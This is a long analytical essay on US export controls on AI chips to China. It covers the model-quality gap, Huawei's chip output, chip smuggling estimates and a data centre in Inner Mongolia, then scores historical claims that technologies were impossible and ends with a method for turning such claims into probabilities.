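Two months later the situation had reversed. By 8 December, American companies held all top ten places on the Artificial Analysis index, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026). The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, came twelfth with 47 points, 18 behind Claude Fable 5.2, whereas the gap in January had been 4 points. Part of the change comes from a new version of the index, which gives 60 percent of the weight to questions that developers cannot see in advance. But the gap also grew from 12 points to 18 in little more than a month, as the best American score rose by 7 and the best Chinese score by 1. In late November, Ahmed had already warned of a lag of up to nine months in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026).

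At least one measurement thus supports forecasts of a six-to-twelve-month lag, and in July at least one supported forecasts that China would catch up.

The lag also depends on the direction of measurement. The figures above all measure how much earlier an American model was as good as the Chinese one. A policymaker may care more about how long China will need to match today's best American model. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and Scaling01 estimated that Chinese models would match it around March 2027. That 11-month wait is about twice Kimi K3's lag on the same index.

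### How Chinese developers got their chips

The controls did not cut off China's supply. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs data that about 10 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there, and 72 percent in the United States.

Chinese companies got some of their computing power from stockpiles. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent spent billions of dollars hoarding Nvidia chips, according to TechCentral. Chips work for years, so a ban has little effect on the models that a well-stocked company trains in the first year or two.

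Nvidia also designed chips to comply with the rules. The first rules limited a chip's arithmetic speed and the speed of its connections to other chips, so Nvidia sold China the H800, which matched the H100 at the arithmetic used in AI but had slower connections. The US banned its sale to China in 2023, and Nvidia replaced it with the H20, which was much slower at arithmetic but had fast memory, so it worked well for running trained models.

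In 2025 the US government stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China and then allowed them again. China had used a chokepoint of its own by cutting off supplies of rare-earth minerals and magnets. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said China would not resume exports of critical materials unless the US allowed the sales. Even so, Nvidia reported that August that it had sold no H20s in China during the previous quarter.

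A similar thing happened with the more powerful H200. The Council on Foreign Relations warned that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make until 2028 or 2029. The warning was reasonable, because an H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, and three million would equal more than three years of Huawei's output at its 2026 level. But Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) reported that shipments had stalled with regulators by the spring of 2026.

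Chinese companies could also rent time on chips in foreign data centres, because the 2022 rules covered the export of chips but not their remote use. Estimates based on customs records count a chip in the country that receives it, so they miss this computing power.

Smuggling probably supplied more than any of the legal exceptions of recent years. Epoch estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's computing power. The range is wide because people outside the trade can observe so little of it. Some of the evidence comes from mismatched trade statistics. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports.

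Finally, developers can use Chinese chips, chiefly Huawei's Ascend series. SemiAnalysis reported in 2025 that DeepSeek still answered most of its users' questions on Western hardware, and that an attempt to use Huawei chips had delayed the training of its next model. The delivery company Meituan has since claimed that it trained a trillion-parameter model on a cluster of 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether that claim is plausible and whether China can train frontier models entirely on its own hardware.

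### What DeepSeek's training cost leaves out

In early 2025 many people took DeepSeek as proof that the controls had failed, largely because the company quoted a training cost of a few million dollars. The figure is plausible for what it covers. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek-V3 took 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Chips as fast as the H100, running at 30 percent of full speed, would need about 3.1 million chip-hours, which would cost $6 million to $9 million at $2 to $3 an hour.

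But this is the price of renting chips for one successful training run. It leaves out the experiments behind the design, the failed runs, the researchers' salaries and the cost of serving users. It also omits the further training that turned V3 into R1, which by Epoch's estimates added about 18 percent to the computation. And a company that cannot easily rent advanced chips has to own them. Huxiu relays an estimate that the American side has computing power equal to 1.8 million Nvidia B300s, more than 36 times what DeepSeek has, which would give DeepSeek the equivalent of about 50,000 at most. At Epoch's price of $40,000 each, those would cost up to $2 billion, more than two hundred times the price of the V3 run. The estimate of DeepSeek's computing power dates from nearly two years after V3, so the ratio is only a rough guide.

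DeepSeek was efficient, though less so than the headlines implied. Epoch's index scores Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, at 130 and the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 at 137. Epoch estimates that the Claude model took about eight times as much computation to train. If methods improve sixfold a year, nine months of ordinary progress would account for a factor of about four, leaving DeepSeek about twice as efficient as the trend would predict. Even that may overstate DeepSeek's efficiency, because Epoch labels its figure for the Claude model speculative and, by Kaplan's account, such outside estimates are usually too high.

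### Huawei's output

The controls have limited the quantity of chips far more clearly than the quality of models. Epoch estimates that Huawei made about 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, against 4.5 million and 5.9 million for Nvidia. These counts understate the gap in computing power, because the average Huawei chip in 2026 will do about a seventh of the arithmetic of the average Nvidia chip. With a quarter as many chips, Huawei would produce less than 4 percent of Nvidia's computing power that year, or 6 percent at the end of Epoch's range most favourable to Huawei.

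Huawei's chips thus pass the existence test easily. They do worse on cost. Epoch assumes a price of about $20,000 for the Ascend 950DT, Huawei's best chip of 2026, which is half the price of a B300. The B300 still does about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar. The two chips have roughly equal memory speed per dollar, so the Huawei chip is a better buy for some work than for other work. Huawei fails the volume test by a wide margin.

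Memory is the main reason. An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor. Without it, the processor sits idle waiting for data. South Korean companies make most of the supply, and Chinese makers were producing very little at the start of 2026. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025, found processors from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had stockpiled and smuggled both the processors and the memory.

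Epoch built its 2026 estimate by adding up the memory that Huawei could get from each source:

| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower Chinese memory | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled foreign memory | 80,000 |

About a third of the total depends on foreign memory, and Epoch expects Huawei to use up the stockpile in 2026. Half depends on a workaround, the 950PR chip, which Huawei designed for the stage at which a model reads the user's question. That stage takes a lot of arithmetic but little data transfer to and from memory, so the chip can use the slower memory that Chinese factories make in quantity. This leaves the scarce, faster memory for writing the answers.

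Epoch does not expect the shortage to ease soon. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay near 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as Chinese factories supply that year, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. By then, Huawei's weaker processors will have begun to matter more than the memory, because SMIC cannot print circuits as dense as TSMC's.

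Ren was right that clustering helps. Huawei links 384 chips into one fast system, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72, and Epoch thinks this is where Huawei competes best. But clustering makes up for weak chips by using more of them, so it doesn't help a company that can't make enough. In September 2026 Huawei shelved its plan to sell AI chips abroad because demand at home exceeded what it could supply (Shilov 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*).

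### A data centre in Inner Mongolia

Outsiders can partly check these estimates with satellite photographs. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, a report for Epoch, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China. They counted the cooling units in the photographs and worked out how much heat the units could remove. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so this gave them the power available for computing. They then assumed that Huawei had filled each building with the chips it was selling four months before the building opened.

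The estimate for Horinger was about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 of the older 910Bs, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times the central estimate and about eight times the top of the range. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

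The campus has grown quickly from a small base. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, it had 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025, 41,000 in May 2026 and 81,000 in August. Epoch expects 104,000 by the end of December, when another building should open. It expects slower growth after that, to 141,000 by early 2028, because Huawei had just one more building under construction in August.

Horinger, a single Chinese site built on Chinese-designed chips, still has enough computing power on paper for a frontier training run. If its chips ran at 30 percent of their full speed, they would together perform about 2.4 × 10^19 operations a second and finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about seven weeks. Most of the Claude models of 2026 took less computation than that. If Huawei's software kept the chips at 15 percent of full speed, the run would take about fourteen weeks. A limit on the size of a single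 run would therefore not explain why Chinese models trail.

The shortage also affects everything else developers need chips for, including experiments and serving users. According to SemiAnalysis, Chinese companies have adapted by answering many users' requests in one large batch, which gets more work out of each chip but makes each user wait longer. The prices of Chinese models also suggest a strain. In April, CAISI found DeepSeek V4 cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. By December, Huxiu reported, Zhipu's GLM-5.4 cost $5.08 per task on the Artificial Analysis tests and scored 42, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol cost $1.01 and scored 57.

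### Scoring the forecasts

| Date | Source | Forecast or claim | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Ren Zhengfei | Clusters make the controls no cause for worry | Wrong about volume |
| August 2025 | Huawei executive | Chinese chip firms have largely overcome the curbs | Wrong about volume |
| December 2025 | Council on Foreign Relations | Huawei cannot close the gap with Nvidia | Held so far |
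| To mid-2026 | American policymakers | China is 6 to 12 months behind | Right on some tests, too long on others |
| July 2026 | Ryan Fedasiuk | China has caught up | Overtaken within five months |
| July 2026 | scaling01 | China will match Mythos Preview around March 2027 | Open |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Huawei's output may stay near 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028 without foreign memory | Open |

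Forecasts of chip output have been more accurate than forecasts of model quality. Forecasters can predict output by counting factories, memory and machines, which all change slowly. To predict model quality, they also have to guess how fast methods will improve, how much followers will copy and which tests will be in use by then.

### Failed controls or a delayed effect

People who think the controls failed point out that Chinese models have stayed within months of American ones for four years, although Chinese developers have far fewer chips. The models' lag on Epoch's index fell from 14 months to an average of four while the controls were in force. The controls also guaranteed customers for Huawei, which expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) described American policy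 as at a crossroads after Kimi K3.

People who think the controls work with a delay reply that stockpiles, compliant chips and smuggling postponed the shortage, which is now arriving. The Council on Foreign Relations argued that the shortage would get worse because China's demand for computing is growing exponentially. The widening gap of late 2026 fits that account. Ahmed attributed the slippage to export controls and immature Chinese chips, but also to American companies' crackdown on distillation, which has nothing to do with chips.

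Deciding between them would require a comparison with a China that had faced no controls, which nobody can observe. The data also cannot be used to compare the periods before and after the controls, because Epoch's index begins in January 2023, three months after the first rules. The early 14-month lag in the index may be an effect of the controls, or it may be that Chinese companies started late on chatbots and would have caught up anyway.

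How long the controls delayed Chinese companies depends heavily on how much computing power they would have bought without them. With a tenth as much as American companies and a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency, they need about 15 months to reproduce an American model through better methods alone. With a third as much, they would have needed 7 months, so the controls delayed them by 8. But China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so they might not have been able to afford that many chips. With only an eighth as much computing power, they would have needed 14 months, and the controls added about six weeks. The real lag is less than 14 months, though not less than 7, because Chinese developers also copy.

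Over the same period, American companies began using their own models to do research, which Huxiu counts among the reasons for the widening gap. That advantage would exist without export controls, although a shortage of chips would make it harder for Chinese companies to do the same. American companies have also kept some of their best models from the public. If the strongest American model is one that outsiders can't test, the real lag is longer than the published one.

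Each side can also explain away evidence against it. Supporters of the controls can attribute a narrow gap between American and Chinese models to smuggling, loopholes and poor enforcement, while critics can attribute a wide one to American talent, money or secrecy. The next two years should narrow the disagreement somewhat. If Epoch is right that Huawei will use up its stockpiled foreign memory in 2026, and the controls work with a delay, their effect should be greatest in 2027 and 2028. If Chinese models are still four to nine months behind then, while Huawei's output stays near 1 percent of Nvidia's and smuggling does not grow to make up the shortfall, it would become hard to maintain that the number of chips determines how far behind they are.

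## How often such claims hold

Newcomb's flying machine, Bickerton's Moon rocket and the 1977 limit on optical lithography are famous because experts were wrong about them, so they can't show how often experts misjudge what is impossible. Arthur C. Clarke included the first two in *Profiles of the Future* (1962) to show how prophets go astray, so he had no reason to include sceptics who turned out to be right. A base rate (how often claims of the same kind have turned out true) has to include the claims that held, which people forget.

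The distortion can be enormous. Suppose that only 10 percent of impossibility claims fail, and that people are 50 times as likely to remember a failure as a success. For every nine successes they remember, they will remember 50 failures, so 85 percent of the claims they know about will be wrong. In general,

remembered odds of failure = true odds of failure × how much likelier people are to remember a failure

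Nobody knows the last factor, so a collection of failures is compatible with almost any base rate.

Some of the forgotten claims were sound. In 1775 the Academy of Sciences in Paris announced that it would no longer examine designs for perpetual-motion machines, in effect claiming that no machine can run forever without a source of energy. That claim has held for 250 years.

Collections of predicted limits that proved wrong also leave out forecasts that were too optimistic. In 2002, Pat Gelsinger, Intel's chief technology officer, predicted that processors would run at 30 gigahertz by 2010, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Favorite Forecast Fallacies*. Intel released a 3.8-gigahertz chip in 2004, but ten years later ordinary processors had not doubled that speed because faster chips use too much power. Fred Pollack, also of Intel, had shown in 1999 where the trend in heat was leading.

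A fair sample has to consist of claims that somebody chose before knowing how they would turn out.

### China's list of 35 chokepoints

The best candidate is a series of 35 articles published in 2018 by Science and Technology Daily, the newspaper of China's science ministry. Each covered a technology for which China depended on foreign suppliers. The technologies include lithography machines, phone chips, bearing steel, battery separators and iCLIP, a laboratory method for finding where proteins attach to RNA. CSET, a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University, described the series in English in 2022. According to CSET's *35 key stranglehold technologies*, a translation of an official summary, China could not produce these things "in sufficient quality or quantity", which leaves open whether it could make them at all.

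At least three people or organisations have since counted how many of the 35 "stranglehold" technologies China has overcome. *China's 35 Critical Technologies*, a blog post by the hardware vendor DiskMFR, reviewed public announcements. Zhang's *China's self-sufficiency in 35 critical "stranglehold" technologies* (2025) translated a Chinese article that sorted the technologies by progress. The state broadcaster, CGTN, gave its count in a short introduction to a video, *The Art of Governance* (2026).

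| Date | Source | Overcome | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2023 | DiskMFR | At least 21 of 35 | Public announcements |
| May 2025 | Zhang | 60 to 70 percent, or 21 to 24 | "Broken foreign monopolies" at the start, "partial progress" at the end |
| May 2026 | CGTN | 32 of 35 | "Fundamental breakthroughs", undefined |

None of these is a careful audit. DiskMFR lists a foreign design assembled in a Chinese plant among the developments in aircraft engine housings. The categories in the article Zhang translated, read literally, add up to more than 35, partly because the article counts EUV separately from other lithography machines. It also says that a Shanghai company had delivered immersion lithography machines by May 2025, although the first reports of Chinese production came in July 2026 and concerned a newer firm. But it understates progress on chips, putting SMIC in trial production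 at 7 nanometres almost two years after Huawei began selling phones with SMIC's 7-nanometre processors. Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?* describes SMIC's engineers as working around the clock to expand that output.

Individual technologies are more informative than the totals. The table uses facts from DiskMFR and Zhang.

| Technology | Position in the 2018 series | Later position | Tests passed |
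|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar (laser sensors for self-driving cars) | One American firm had over 80 percent of the market | Two Chinese firms compete worldwide | Existence, cost and volume |
| Indium tin oxide targets, for coating screens | China imported about half of what it used | Price fell from 8,000 to 1,300 yuan a kilogram | Existence and cost |
| Heavy-duty gas turbines | Mostly imported technology | A 50-megawatt Chinese turbine ran at full load in 2020 | Existence |
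| Phone operating systems | Android and iOS had 99.9 percent of the market | Huawei's system has over 4 percent | Existence, some volume |
| High-end scientific instruments | Electron microscopes imported | Over 90 percent still imported | Volume not passed |
| iCLIP | Few experienced laboratories | Slow adoption | None clearly |

The price of the screen-coating material fell by 84 percent once a Chinese team could make it, which suggests that the old price was due more to a lack of competition than to the difficulty of making it. The gas turbine meets a much lower standard, since the largest foreign turbines produce more than ten times as much power.

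A technology can also be developed and then find few buyers. The Asymmetric, a newsletter on industrial competition, describes the case of ballpoint pens, which were not on the list. The Chinese science ministry started a project in 2011 to make the steel for the tips, and a state steelmaker succeeded after five years and 60 million yuan. But the new tips did not suit the Swiss machine tools and the Japanese and German inks that Chinese pen makers already used, and the quantities were too small to justify a separate production line. China reportedly still imports 80 percent of its pen tips.

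CSET found the same reluctance among buyers of the technologies on the list. Many Chinese companies bought foreign components because they doubted the quality of domestic ones, and inventions by Chinese universities often found no commercial use. Import figures therefore reflect what companies buy when they can buy freely, and they would choose differently if the supply stopped. Caixin Global (2026) used trade data to measure dependence and found that China's strategic imports from the United States had declined overall, although it remained more than 30 percent dependent in 158 categories of goods. Some of those categories will be real chokepoints, and others will be goods that China could replace if it had to.

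The counts give a rough annual rate if we assume that the same share s of the remaining dependencies disappears each year, so that the fraction left after t years is (1 − s)^t. CGTN's count leaves 3 of 35 after eight years, which is a rate of 26 percent a year, and half the list would be gone in a little over two years. With 21 overcome after seven years, the rate is 12 percent and half would be gone in about five years. The article in Zhang's translation names only ten technologies as fully or nearly replaced. Counting just those, the rate is 5 percent and half would be gone in about fourteen years.

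The list provides a fixed number of claims to check, but the share that held depends almost entirely on who counts. That share might not apply to technologies that nobody was trying to replace, because the newspaper chose dependencies that worried it and the government then spent money on them. Interests affected the list from the beginning. Its editor, Liu Yadong, was campaigning against official boasting about Chinese science, according to PolicyCN. The expert quoted on lithography was the general manager of China's own lithography company, according to CSET's appendix, *Key Details of the 35 "Chokepoint" Technologies*. He would have gained from more attention to the problem.

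### Forecasts that researchers have scored

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) evaluates 81 forecasts about the weapons and equipment of 2020. The forecasts came from five sources published in the 1990s, including a think-tank report and a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists judged the forecasts in their own fields, giving 1 if a forecast had come true, 0 if it had not, and a fraction for partial success. Each forecast received at least four judgments, and the average score was 0.76.

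An older study found much lower accuracy. According to Kott and Perconti, Fye and colleagues reported in 2013 that forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded 38 to 39 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent of the time for longer-range forecasts.

The two studies used different standards. Fye and colleagues required the event to happen within 30 percent of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted year. If a forecast made in 1996 predicted a technology for 2020, 24 years ahead, it would have to arrive between about 2013 and 2027. Kott and Perconti asked only whether it was available by 2020, in any advanced country, as a fully tested system, a commercial product or equipment in experimental use. If it arrived in 2005, they would count the forecast as a success, while Fye and colleagues would count it as a failure. Forecasters seem much better at judging what will exist than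 when it will arrive, which weakens claims that a capability will stay below some level until a given date.

Accuracy also varied by subject. The 38 forecasts about sensors, networks and other information technology averaged 0.87, while the 43 about vehicles, weapons and protection averaged 0.65. Kott and Perconti found that chance was unlikely to explain the difference. An earlier study by Albright, which they cite, found that forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000 were about 80 percent correct for computers and communications and less than 50 percent correct in other fields.

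A sceptic who had denied all 43 physical forecasts would have been right about 13 to 16 of them (30 to 37 percent), depending on how one counts the half-successes. The same sceptic would have been right about only 2 to 6 of the 38 information forecasts. These rates are a better guide to the value of doubt than any list of blunders, but they cover only technologies that some expert thought promising, and they show only whether the technology came to exist.

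Only a few of the 81 forecasts (at least five) predicted that something would not happen, and the average mixes them with the rest. One correctly predicted that tanks would be no lighter than in the 1990s, and another wrongly predicted that networks would be unable to distribute images on the battlefield. The closest to a balanced test is a study of mental health care forecasts by Parente and Anderson-Parente, which Kott and Perconti also summarise. In 1981 forecasters predicted that nine developments would occur by 2011 and nine would not, and 13 of the 18 predictions were correct. Random guessing would do at least that well about 5 percent of the time.

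Kott and Perconti removed the conditions from forecasts before scoring them, so "possible if research succeeds" became "will be available". Engineers' judgments about EUV lost their conditions in a similar way. The assessors worked for the army and scored the forecasts two years before they fell due. The biggest gap, which Kott and Perconti point out themselves, is that they did not count technologies that nobody had predicted, and those are the ones that exceed supposed limits.

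### Soviet uranium and German heavy water

Two cases from the Second World War concern materials, where a ceiling depends on someone's estimate of a supply.

General Leslie Groves, who ran the American atomic bomb project, expected the Soviet Union to take up to twenty years to build a bomb, an estimate he based heavily on its supposed lack of uranium. Groves had been buying up the world's known rich ore, most of it from the Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo, and in 1944 the United States and Britain set up a joint trust to control the supply. The physicist Leo Szilard recalled that James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, told him Groves had said there was no uranium in Russia.

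The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American one. It had seized about 100 tons of uranium oxide in Germany in 1945, and it opened mines in Central Asia, Czechoslovakia and eastern Germany, using a great deal of forced and conscripted labour. Groves controlled rich ore, but uranium is widespread. The Congo ore contained as much as 65 percent uranium oxide, while after the war the Americans themselves considered 0.3 percent a good find. A country using the poorer ore has to dig out about 200 times as much rock for the same uranium, a severe expense that Stalin was willing to bear.

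Spies also helped the Soviets, whose first bomb copied the American design, so the four years do not measure the effect of uranium alone. But other forecasters did better without knowing about the spies. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, the scientific administrators above Groves, told the secretary of war that a capable country could catch up in three or four years. They based this on a rival's general scientific and industrial strength. In July 1949, a few weeks before the Soviet test, the CIA still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date.

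Germany was partly responsible for its shortage of heavy water. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Graphite and heavy water, which is water made with a heavier form of hydrogen, both work. In early 1941 the physicist Walther Bothe measured how many neutrons graphite absorbs and got a figure high enough to rule it out.

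His graphite was almost certainly impure. Boron absorbs slow neutrons about 200,000 times as strongly as carbon, so five boron atoms per million carbon atoms double the absorption. In America, Szilard knew about this problem and pressed manufacturers for purer graphite, which Enrico Fermi's team used in the first working reactor, in Chicago in December 1942.

The Germans gave up the alternative and chose heavy water, which left them dependent on its only large source, a Norwegian factory that the Allies could attack. Saboteurs damaged the factory in February 1943, American bombers attacked it that November, and in February 1944 saboteurs sank a ferry carrying much of the remaining stock. The last German experiment, in early 1945, used about a ton and a half of heavy water and fell short of a chain reaction.

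Bothe's faulty measurement was only part of the reason Germany chose heavy water over graphite. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, worked out that impurities could explain Bothe's result and told the army. Officials there decided that pure graphite would cost too much, while Norwegian heavy water seemed easy to get. On this account, favoured by the historian Mark Walker, the decision against graphite came to rest on cost, which the war then changed.

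### Why shortages seldom prove a good essential

The economist Mancur Olson gave a general reason to expect such workarounds in *The Economics of the Wartime Shortage* (1963), a study of Britain's food supply in the Napoleonic Wars and the two world wars. People need nourishment, and they can get it from many combinations of foods. No one food is essential, and neither is any one source of it. When a country loses a good, it has to meet the same need in the next cheapest way, and the damage is the extra cost:

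loss = cost of the substitute − cost of the original

If imported wheat costs 10 million pounds and replacing it at home takes 15 million pounds' worth of labour and land, losing the imports makes the country 5 million pounds worse off. An enemy who measures the harm by all the bread made from that wheat will greatly overestimate it.

Britain imported about two-thirds of its food before the Second World War, and during the war its imports of food and animal feed roughly halved. Farmers ploughed up pasture, since an acre of wheat or potatoes feeds many more people than an acre of grass for cattle. Millers used more of each grain, the government rationed scarce foods, and the population did not go hungry. Diets became duller and farming took up labour that could have been used elsewhere, which are the drawbacks Olson had in mind.

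German industry coped with a more specialised shortage in much the same way. American bombers attacked the ball-bearing factories at Schweinfurt in 1943 because planners thought almost every weapon needed bearings. German firms drew on stocks, imported bearings from Sweden and redesigned machines to use fewer or simpler ones. After the war, the US Strategic Bombing Survey found that the attacks had no measurable effect on essential arms production.

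The 1944 attack on German oil had a very different result. By the survey's figures, synthetic plants' output of aviation fuel fell from 175,000 tons in April to 5,000 in September, and the German air force could no longer train pilots properly or fly its new aircraft. Olson's formula accounts for the difference if it includes whether the country has the resources to make a substitute. The substitute for lost oil was more synthetic oil, which needed steel, labour and time, and Germany had none to spare by 1944. The shortage was also too sudden for factories to redesign engines, which takes longer than a month.

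Applying Olson's argument therefore means asking what a missing input does, what else could do it, and how much time and spare capacity the other side has. The argument does not apply to an input with no substitute at any price. For example, a rocket needs some kind of propellant and a reactor needs fissile material.

### The claims scored

The table lists the main necessity claims from lithography, aerospace, cryptography and AI, and the two wartime cases. "Practice" means current engineering practice. I classify each claim by its actual support, which was weaker than Newcomb, Bickerton and the lithographers of 1977 thought. The delay is the time between the claim and the first known counterexample.

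| Date | Claim | Kind of limit | Existence | Cost and volume | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1901 | A flying machine needs a new metal or force to carry a man | Practice | Broken | Dearer than trains for decades | 2 years |
| 1926 | Chemical fuels are too weak to reach the Moon | Practice | Broken | Very costly, few flights | 33 years |
| 1940 | Gas turbines are too heavy for aircraft | Practice | False when made | Became standard | None |
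| 1941 | Graphite will not do, so a reactor needs heavy water | Practice | Broken | Graphite reactors worked at scale | Under 2 years |
| 1945 | Lack of uranium will hold up a Soviet bomb for up to 20 years | Denied access | Broken | Huge mining effort | 4 years |
| 1945 | A 3,000-mile missile is impracticable for many years | Economics | Broken | Costly, but built in numbers | 12 years |
| 1949 | Perfect secrecy needs a key as long as the message | Theorem | Held | Not applicable | None so far |
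| 1975 | Secret messages need a key shared beforehand | Practice | False when made | Now protects most internet traffic | None |
| 1977 | Light cannot print features finer than 1.44 micrometres | Practice | Broken | Became standard | About 6 years |
| 1977 | Factoring a 129-digit number takes 40 quadrillion years | Practice | Broken | One number, 600 volunteers | 17 years |
| 1989 | One-way functions used as black boxes give no provable key exchange | Theorem | Held | Not applicable | None so far |
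| 1995 | Conventional optics cannot go below 0.18 micrometres | Practice | Broken | Became standard | 7 years at most |
| 2002 | Optical printing will not reach 45 nm without an invention | Practice | Held; the invention came | Not applicable | None |
| 2005 | Ordinary computers cannot break 256-bit elliptic curves | Practice | Apparently broken | Unknown | About 21 years |
| 2012 | Diffie-Hellman groups used as black boxes give no identity-based encryption | Theorem | Held; another route found in 2017 | Other route too slow to use | None so far |
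| 2012 | Breaking RSA-2048 takes a billion qubits | Practice | Undecided; estimates fell, no machine exists | Unknown | Unknown |
| 2016 | 7 nm without EUV costs too much | Economics | Not in dispute | Broadly right; TSMC sold such chips, then adopted EUV | Not applicable |
| 2019 | Only EUV allows 7 nm at production scale | Practice | False when made | TSMC already at scale | None |
| 2020 | Without EUV, China cannot go beyond 7 nm | Denied access | Held so far, if N+3 counts as 7 nm | Not applicable | None so far |
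| 2022 | Export controls will hold China at 14 nm | Denied access | False when made | Low yield, high cost | None |
| 2023 | Dangerous AI models need 10^26 FLOP | Practice | Broken | Within many organisations' budgets | About 3 years |
| 2025 | Huawei cannot close the gap with Nvidia | Denied access | Not in dispute | Held so far on volume | None so far |
| To 2026 | Chinese AI models trail by 6 to 12 months | Denied access | Undecided; right on some tests | Fewer chips, costlier service | Not applicable |
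| Current | Only a quantum computer can factor RSA-2048 | Practice | Held so far | Not applicable | None so far |
| Current | One DUV exposure cannot print finer than about 36 nm | Physical law | Held | Not applicable | None so far |

All four claims backed by a theorem or physical law held. In three of these cases, people still got most of what they wanted another way, using multipatterning in one, codes that no realistic computer can break in another, and a scheme that uses the black box's inner workings in the third.

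Claims backed by engineering practice had the worst record. Eleven of the 14 failed, two have held and one is undecided. Seven of the eleven also failed on cost and volume, because the workaround became ordinary industrial practice, as with jet engines and public-key cryptography. Three of the eleven were already false when they were made, though the people making them could not always have known, since the German jet and GCHQ's codes were secret.

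Of five predictions about denied access, two failed, two have held and one is undecided. The denied party has usually made the technology itself, but late and at a higher cost. The claim that has held most clearly concerns how many chips Huawei can make. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, written for the Washington think tank CSIS, similarly concluded that semiconductor controls can delay China but cannot secure a lasting American lead. Only two claims were mainly economic, of which one held and one failed.

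A speaker's interests are a poor guide to whether a claim is true. Of the seven claims whose speakers had an obvious reason to want to be believed, four failed: Groves's, the estimate for RSA-129 and the two American assumptions about Chinese chips. Three have broadly held: Samsung's on the cost of DUV, Khan and Flynn's on 7 nanometres, and the Council on Foreign Relations' on Huawei. Newcomb, Bickerton, Moore and the referee who rejected Merkle's paper had no such reason and were also wrong. Interests do predict which way speakers exaggerate. ASML and Zeiss stress how much chipmakers need EUV, while Huawei and Chinese state television stress how little the restrictions matter.

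Whether experts stated the conditions on their claims seems to matter more. The 2002 expert, who allowed for the possibility of an invention, and Samsung's engineers, who made claims only about cost, were both right.

Twenty-five claims is a very small sample, and several of them overlap. Four concern chips of about 7 nanometres, and three concern RSA. Of the 13 decided claims about engineering practice, 11 failed. If those 13 were a random sample, that result would be compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 58 to 96 percent. But the sample is not random, because many of the claims were included for being famous. If a failed claim is five times as likely as a successful one to enter such a table, about half of engineering claims fail. If it is 50 times as likely, about one in ten fails.

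## Turning a claimed ceiling into a probability

The share of engineering claims that fail could be anywhere from a tenth to nearly all, so forecasters cannot discount a new claim by a standard amount. They can do better by breaking the claim into parts and estimating how likely each workaround is to succeed, then checking the result against the past record.

### The method step by step

| Step | Input | Output |
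|---|---|---|
| 1. Rewrite the claim | The claim as someone made it | Three dated yes-or-no forecasts: existence, cost and volume |
| 2. Name the kind of limit | The reasons behind the claim | A rough starting probability |
| 3. List the routes round it | What the missing input does | A list of routes, including "something nobody has listed" |
| 4. Estimate each route | The stages it must complete by the date | One probability per route |
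| 5. Combine the routes | Those probabilities and whatever the routes share | The probability that the existence forecast comes true |
| 6. Add delay and penalty | Figures for cost, yield and capacity | Probabilities for cost, volume and later dates |
| 7. Name the evidence to watch | The weakest assumptions | Events that would change the estimate, and by how much |

Whether a forecast can be scored depends on its wording. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, an article on Chinese lithography, describes the most advanced AI systems as "only possible because of" EUV, with no date, cost or number of chips. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, a website where the American research institute RAND collected predictions from the public, worded its questions more carefully. Its *Will a Chinese organization produce DUV (ArFi) photolithography machines* (2024) required the machine to expose at least 140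 wafers an hour, about half the speed of ASML's latest model, before 1 January 2026, and excluded machines built for research or demonstration. A question on Metaculus, another forecasting website, asked whether China had a "fully functional" EUV machine. The AI Futures Project objected that a single prototype might meet that description many years before factories could use such machines.

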